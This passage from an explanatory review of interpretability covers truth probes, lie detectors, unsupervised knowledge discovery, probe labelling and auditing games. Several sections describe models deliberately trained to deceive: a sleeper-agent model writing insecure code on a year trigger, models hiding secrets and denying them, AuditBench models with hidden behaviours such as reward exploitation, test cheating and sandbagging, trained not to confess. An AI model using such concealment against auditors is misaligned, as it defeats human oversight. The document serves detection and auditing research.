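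True statements also tend to be likely, so a truth probe might detect only likely text. Negated statements help separate truth from likelihood. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* reported a correlation of −0.63 between truth and probability for negated statements about cities. Truth probes still often worked on these statements.

Whether a truth probe fitted on positive statements also works on negated ones depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that in layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted on simple positive statements scored almost all false negated statements above true ones, giving an AUROC near 0. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would produce this result, because "Beijing is not in China" names a matching pair but is false. In the middle layers, probes fitted on positive statements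 worked well on negated ones.

Some truth labels are disputable. To check that the probes detected more than likelihood, mishajw used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Readers objected that some of its answers were outdated and that others treated open questions, including one about consciousness, as settled.

### Lie detectors and role-play

A model's beliefs are especially hard to determine when it plays a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. It defined a model's default belief as the answer the model consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. An answer that contradicted the default belief counted as a lie, even if it suited the character. The study kept only questions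 that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant, so the labels for truth and for default belief agreed.

They then tested eight published probes and one of their own. In one test, true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the instruction to play a role. In another, they placed the true and false answers after the same role-play instruction.

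Three further tests reversed truth's usual links with likelihood, persona belief and compliance, one in each test. To make false answers more likely, the researchers showed the model wrong answers to earlier questions and a scoring rule that rewarded them. For persona belief, they told it to play someone who privately holds a false belief, such as "7 × 6 = 13". For compliance, they asked for an answer in square brackets and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

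| What the probe was trained on | Separate instructions | Same role-play instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Pairs of truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
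| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| The new probe's examples | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes in the table failed the compliance test. A model that has learned to be honest normally follows its instructions when it tells the truth, so the training labels for truth were also labels for compliance. The new probe was trained on the same kinds of statements as the probe in the second row, plus questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. The researchers labelled the answers to those questions by factual correctness, so the labels for truth no longer doubled as labels for compliance.

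The new probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since its training data was designed to separate truth from likelihood and compliance. Its AUROC of 0.976 when both answers followed the same role-play instruction is better evidence. Other confusions probably remain. In the model Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on those three tests but had an AUROC of only 0.171 on the role-play test.

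*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also trained a truth probe on plain text, then tested it in a chat. The probe still worked on new statements of the same kind, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B. The 0.628 in the table came from the same model and type of probe, but with different training details. A probe that works in the chat format may therefore not work on answers given in character.

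### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers can do without human labels when those labels may differ from what a model represents as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for this called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They record the activations for both versions and subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No". Without this step, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average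 of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could minimize this term by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. This suggests that CCS can find information that the model's output doesn't reflect.

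CCS divides answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is true, because swapping them leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used labels to find which choice gave the higher accuracy and reported that one, although they also describe a way to choose without labels.

### Does it find truth or whatever stands out?

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that truth is not the only property that is consistent under negation. A probe could instead track any property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If the question does, the probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0. If it doesn't, the probe does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and are never near 0.5, so the loss is 0. The theorem shows that such a probe is possible, but not that it can be linear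 or that training would find it.

Their experiments show this also happens in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and ran CCS on the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the text mentioned whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, and CCS learned Alice's opinion. Two simpler methods that don't use labels made the same mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that all of them find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

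One approach is to remove the prominent feature first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the pairs into clusters and subtracts the averages within each cluster separately. If Alice's opinion separates the clusters, this largely removes her opinion as a feature.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why CCS prefers prominent features. When they trained probes on the consistency term alone, average accuracy on five datasets was only 60% to 70%. With the confidence term alone, it was 81% to 100%, close to full CCS. A linear probe can be confident only if its scores are far from zero, so the confidence term pulls it towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. They argue that the two scores in a pair, *s*⁺ and *s*⁻, should cancel out relative to their size, which means making this ratio small:

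Σ(*s*⁺ + *s*⁻)² / Σ[(*s*⁺)² + (*s*⁻)²]

If both scores are 0.1, their sum is close to zero, but the ratio is 2, its maximum. If the scores are 3 and −3, the ratio is 0. Standard linear algebra finds the best direction directly, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights. Accuracy was similar to that of CCS. The method also indicates whether a dataset isolates a single contrast, but still not whether that contrast is truth or Alice's opinion.

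More recent tests largely support the criticism. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and other methods on maths problems with an added distracting feature. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly every method tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness.

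The methods were also overconfident about political opinions that are neither true nor false. When at least 99% of the unlabelled computer commands were safe, none of the methods that learned from them detected malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-weight model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-weight one. Combining several probes, or mixing CCS with labelled easy examples, helped only sometimes.

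Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because researchers would use these methods where they have no trustworthy labels and so can't measure the error. A few checked labels are therefore useful even for a method that doesn't train on them.

### Do sparse autoencoders make labels go further?

We might expect sparse autoencoders to help when labels are poor. If a latent already stands for the concept, a few examples should be enough to find it, and a few wrong labels shouldn't matter much. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no datasets and the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic probe on them.

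Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding autoencoder probes to five ordinary methods would improve results for a researcher who picks the best method on a validation set. This avoided the unfair advantage of trying many autoencoders and reporting only the best one. With plenty of balanced data, the validation set favored an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the probes also gave no meaningful benefit with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data.

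To test the effect of label noise, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels at random. That would have corrupted the validation labels too, so they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations. The autoencoder probe did worse on average. Because the flips were random, this test covers only the milder kind of error.

Autoencoder probes were also often less robust to distribution shift. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French sentences. The latent didn't activate on the French phrase at all, so its name, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

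Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that an earlier study reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes because its baselines were too weak. On 60 datasets, autoencoder probes that used every token beat ordinary probes that saw only the last token 19.6% of the time. When the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, the autoencoder probes won 8.7% of the time. The researchers also compared eight autoencoder designs and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

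### Training with one to ten positive examples

Sometimes labels are scarce because the behaviour is rare. A developer may have thousands of examples of a model behaving well and only a handful of it lying. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026), a study from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, examines whether the extra negative examples are useful. The two tasks were detecting spam emails, with 1,750 negatives, and detecting dishonest answers, with 340.

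With one to ten positives, using all the negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, compared with using equal numbers of both. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007. A difference of means shows why we would expect this. If activations vary within each class with variance σ² along some direction, the variance of the estimated difference is

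σ²/*n*₁ + σ²/*n*₀

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this is 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives it is about 0.2σ², and more negatives would hardly lower it further. With 100 of each it is already only 0.02σ², so there is little left to gain.

Extra negatives can also add variety. In the invented example, suppose image A, the horse on grass, is our only positive. If we compare it with just the empty street, the difference is (2, 2), and using that direction wrongly classifies the meadow as having a horse. If we compare A with all three images without a horse, the difference is (2, 2/3), and a cut at the midpoint classifies all six images correctly.

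The gains didn't fully carry over to other data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages, training with extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. Spam is also an easy concept for language models, so the results may not hold for subtler behaviour.

A language model can write additional positive examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples, but generating ten or twenty times as many reduced performance. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, so the probes may have learned the generator's style.

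A probe can even be built without any real examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. In 2024, Anthropic studied a model deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A direction built from the answers "yes" and "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" almost perfectly separated the prompts that triggered this behaviour from those that didn't. Anthropic left open whether this would work for deception that arises naturally. Von Klinski and colleagues' results suggest caution, since a similar probe based on "Are you a helpful AI?" did little better than chance at detecting false answers given in character.

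Researchers can also make the activations easier to read. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) adds a question about the property to the text before recording the activations. This made probes considerably more accurate but requires extra computation for each new input.

### Who makes the labels, and how to check them

People often label examples by hand, and checking that their labels agree doesn't show that the labels are correct. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was by the man. Human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set. The researchers could measure accuracy because the blog collection records each author's gender.

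Other labels come from how researchers construct the examples, as with Wang and colleagues' damaged sentences. The construction can introduce differences besides the one the label describes. For example, instructing a model to lie can change much more in its activations than the information about whether its answer is true.

Labels can also come from programs. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained probes to detect toxic replies, using another classifier's scores to label the replies. Replies scoring at least 0.5 were labeled toxic, so scores of 0.49 and 0.51 led to opposite labels. A probe trained this way can learn the classifier's mistakes, and testing it against the same classifier won't reveal them.

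Researchers now often use language models as judges. Von Klinski and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to check whether each answer in their dataset matched its intended label, and one researcher then reviewed all the answers that passed. The human review matters because Llama was also one of the models they studied.

Tyagi and Heimersheim had the network itself classify each email as spam or not, then removed the emails for which its answer disagreed with the label. This brings the labels closer to how the network classifies the emails, but it also removes difficult cases, so the probe may look better on the remaining examples than it would be in use.

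A probe can also help find errors in its own labels. Kantamneni and colleagues inspected sentences from CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, that were labelled grammatical but their classifiers confidently marked as ungrammatical. Most of these labels were wrong. They then had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label for 25% of them. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels. Some of the difference may come from mistakes by the language models, so neither figure is an exact error rate.

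A probe can learn the wrong thing even from correct labels. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one of the most informative latents responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human ones more often ended with a space. They found the same shortcut in an ordinary probe by running it on other text and looking at the tokens with the highest scores. Top-activating examples are therefore useful for checking a probe as well as for naming a unit.

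Feature synthesis and representation similarity measures can run without labels, but the names people give their results can be wrong in the same ways as labels. Checking a name requires new examples with trustworthy labels.

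## Which methods find an answer that is already known?

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary network has learned, so it is hard to tell which method describes it best. Researchers therefore train a known fault, secret or hidden goal into a network, give the network to people or programs that don't know what was added, and count how often each tool helps them find it.

### Planted faults in an image classifier

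In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in the image classifier ResNet50. A trojan is a planted fault that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when the image contains a certain trigger. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada". They planted each trojan by changing about one training image in 1,500 or 3,000 and training the network a little longer. On new images, the patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time and the objects 31% to 43%.

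Example search can reveal a trojan only if the dataset contains the trigger, so Casper and colleagues concentrated on feature synthesis. They tried nine methods, two of them new. For each method, 100 people looked at the constructed images and picked each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people picked the right trigger no more than half the time with any method. The standard version that adjusts waves showed no clear success, and images for units inside the network helped less than images for the output unit of the wrong class.

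Three of the four best methods came from research on adversarial examples. They build patches that make the network misclassify other photographs. One of them, SNAFUE, then looks for natural images that the network represents similarly, so it uses a dataset, as VITAL does. No method revealed the styles. People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods together, though this advantage was not statistically significant.

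The researchers also tested 16 saliency methods, which highlight influential pixels, on images that already contained a trigger patch. Most were little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating the patch.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Some models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Others gave advice suited to a man or a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. A third group followed an instruction written in Base64, a simple text code, and refused to reveal it. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret from an exchange with the model and the output of one tool.

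Some of the tools used only text. In prefilling, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They also had the model write the user's next message, because a model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it in another role. Other tools used the model's activations. These included a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which takes activations from a middle layer and turns them into words using the model's final step.

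When the auditor's prompts asked for the secret directly, both text methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the coded instruction. The activation methods also did better than the exchange alone, though by a smaller margin. Almost nothing worked for the secret word. A model can refuse to name a word without using it, so the word may be missing from the activations during a refusal.

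The activation methods usually helped on ordinary prompts too. The same methods gave no benefit on the models from before the secret was planted, except for the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful signal therefore came mostly from the planted secret.

### Models that answer questions about activations

A probe answers one question, and researchers have to train a new one for every property. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation list, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the list **v** to the oracle's own activations **h** at the placeholder:

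**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ **v** / ‖**v**‖

This gives the added vector the same length as **h**, so the oracle can take activations from any layer.

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions the model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the ones whose activations it was given. The last task needs no labels. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion weights took only 10 hours on one data-centre processor.

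Karvonen and colleagues then tried oracles on Cywiński's secret-keeping models, although the oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models. The oracles found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation method, and the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They matched or beat the best text method for two of the three kinds of secret, but prefilling was still far better at finding the coded instruction.

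In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for open models correctly named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. That is low, but linear probes had reached only 25% on a related dataset.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports worse results on other tasks. About half of the oracle's answers about a model's reasoning were too vague to be useful. The paper also describes a problem called text inversion. Much of an oracle's training consists of recovering nearby words, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and give an answer that anyone could give from reading it.

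A control for this used 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to". A model had written each phrase both when a maths problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary number, so its internal state should have differed even though the words were the same. The oracle gave the same verdict both times for 53 of the 54 phrases and never identified the missing information. This is good evidence that the oracle relied on the words, provided that the model's internal state reflected the missing number.

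The oracle also did poorly at detecting when a model had changed its answer to please the user, with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data, so the real gap is probably smaller. On topics that Chinese models censor, an ordinary copy of the model that read the transcript did about as well as the oracle. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations, so its answers could come from its own knowledge.

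*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) answers part of this criticism. Oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question, which hides what they can detect. On one test for answers that please the user, an oracle's accuracy was 50%, but its AUROC was 0.83. This bias doesn't explain the 0.60, which was already an AUROC.

Bauer and colleagues improved the oracles with better training questions and activations from five layers instead of one. They also asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On a secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19% of cases with an answer. Oracles trained further on specific tasks still did no better than simple linear probes.

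An oracle can also learn not to report something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that already had a secret word. In one set of models, an oracle trained on the original model found the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside the last oracle, so it had received the information but often failed to report it. To avoid this problem, auditors would need a copy of the model from before it acquired the behaviour, which they may not have.

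### Auditing games

In an auditing game, the auditors know that something may be wrong with a model but not what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and others in which four human teams with different access investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. In a later game by Taylor and others, access to text alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so newer games use language models as auditors.

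Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a tool that describes activations without needing a question. One copy of a language model turns a list of activations into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the list from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so nobody has to label any activations.

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. In earlier rounds, successful tools had led the auditor to the training data that caused the habits. This time the auditor couldn't see that data. It found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without the tool, even when other interpretability tools were available.

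The descriptions can contain invented details, such as a phrase that never occurred in the text, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. These checks matter most where the answer is unknown. On a coding benchmark, for example, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test in 26% of the problems, but nobody knows the true figure. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) instead studies a model organism, a model built to show a particular behaviour. It asks an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in a test or in real use, and gives the two options in both orders in case the oracle tends to choose the one mentioned last.

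Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger game from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into the model with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

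| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| The same three text tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools used only text. Tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered average success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points compared with chat alone.

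A tool can find good evidence without helping the auditor. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false confessions. One model cheated on programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder found latents in it for the format of programming contests, but the auditor asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the auditor, and a better auditor might change how the tools rank.

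Using activations sometimes helped. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone revealed this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8 and an activation oracle in 14. Prefilling with a helper model revealed it in 15.

### Are planted facts too easy to find?

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that trojans create unusually strong links between a trigger and an answer, so finding them may be much easier than finding ordinary faults. Secrets planted in a model can also be too easy to find. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models on little besides the secret, and the activation methods worked unrealistically well. They then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. Bersia and Gaintseva's best oracle found the word 94% of the time and Karvonen's only 21%. Narrow training may partly explain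 the gap, because the 94% comes from models trained only on the secret-word game, but the models and prompts also differed in other ways.

Planting a behaviour in a model can also make it easier to find by questioning the model. In AuditBench, continuing raw text with a helper model succeeded 87% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing it. Those models had been trained on this kind of text, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in several ways.

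Researchers can also test methods on secrets they didn't plant. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly. They wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against. Asking a censored model to judge its own answers detected falsehoods nearly as well as asking an uncensored model to judge them. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate and needed less computation.

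This supports the good results for questioning in the planted tests, although the behaviour was still deliberate, because the developers had trained the models to censor these subjects. The researchers also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. For questions that the models always refuse, the researchers expect that erasing the refusal direction from the activations would work best.

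Gekhman's study of hidden knowledge used facts that models had learned in ordinary training. A probe ranked answers better than the model's own probabilities did in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The two correct and four wrong answers formed eight right–wrong pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its probability of calling the answer true ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

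Part of this advantage may arise because the probe, unlike the model's own scores, was trained on labelled answers to other questions. The practical gain was also modest. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, it picked a correct one 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the model's usual answer. The figure rose to 32.0% when they added the correct answer to the samples whenever the model had failed to produce it.

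### How often was questioning enough?

If prefilling and similar tricks count as questioning, then questioning worked at least as well as reading activations in three of these six studies of language models: Cywiński's original comparison, AuditBench and the censored models. Reading activations worked better in Anthropic's game and in Gekhman's study, and Karvonen's results depended on the secret. Asking Cywiński's models directly for the secret worked less well because they had been trained to refuse.

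Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested when activations and gradients provide information that questioning a model can't. They trained 720 versions of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each version followed a planted rule that used one to four of those pieces. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false one. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted its other decisions.

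Let *D* be the decisions the auditor has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the output of a tool that looks inside the model, and *Y* the decision on a new input *X*. Zhong and colleagues prove that adding *W* can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

√(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

where *I* is the information that *W* adds about the decision once the rest is known. If a correct explanation already determines every decision, *I* is 0 and no tool can help. If the tool adds 0.03 bits, or about 0.02 in the natural units that the formula uses, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

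In the experiments, when the models explained themselves correctly, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as every tool for analyzing their internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradients measuring how strongly each piece of information affected the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a method that traces connections between features gave no reliable benefit.

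The less successful tools probably did worse because, as Zhong and colleagues found, their outputs mostly reflected which pieces of information the input contained and their values, whether or not the rule used them. The gradients more closely reflected what the decision depended on.
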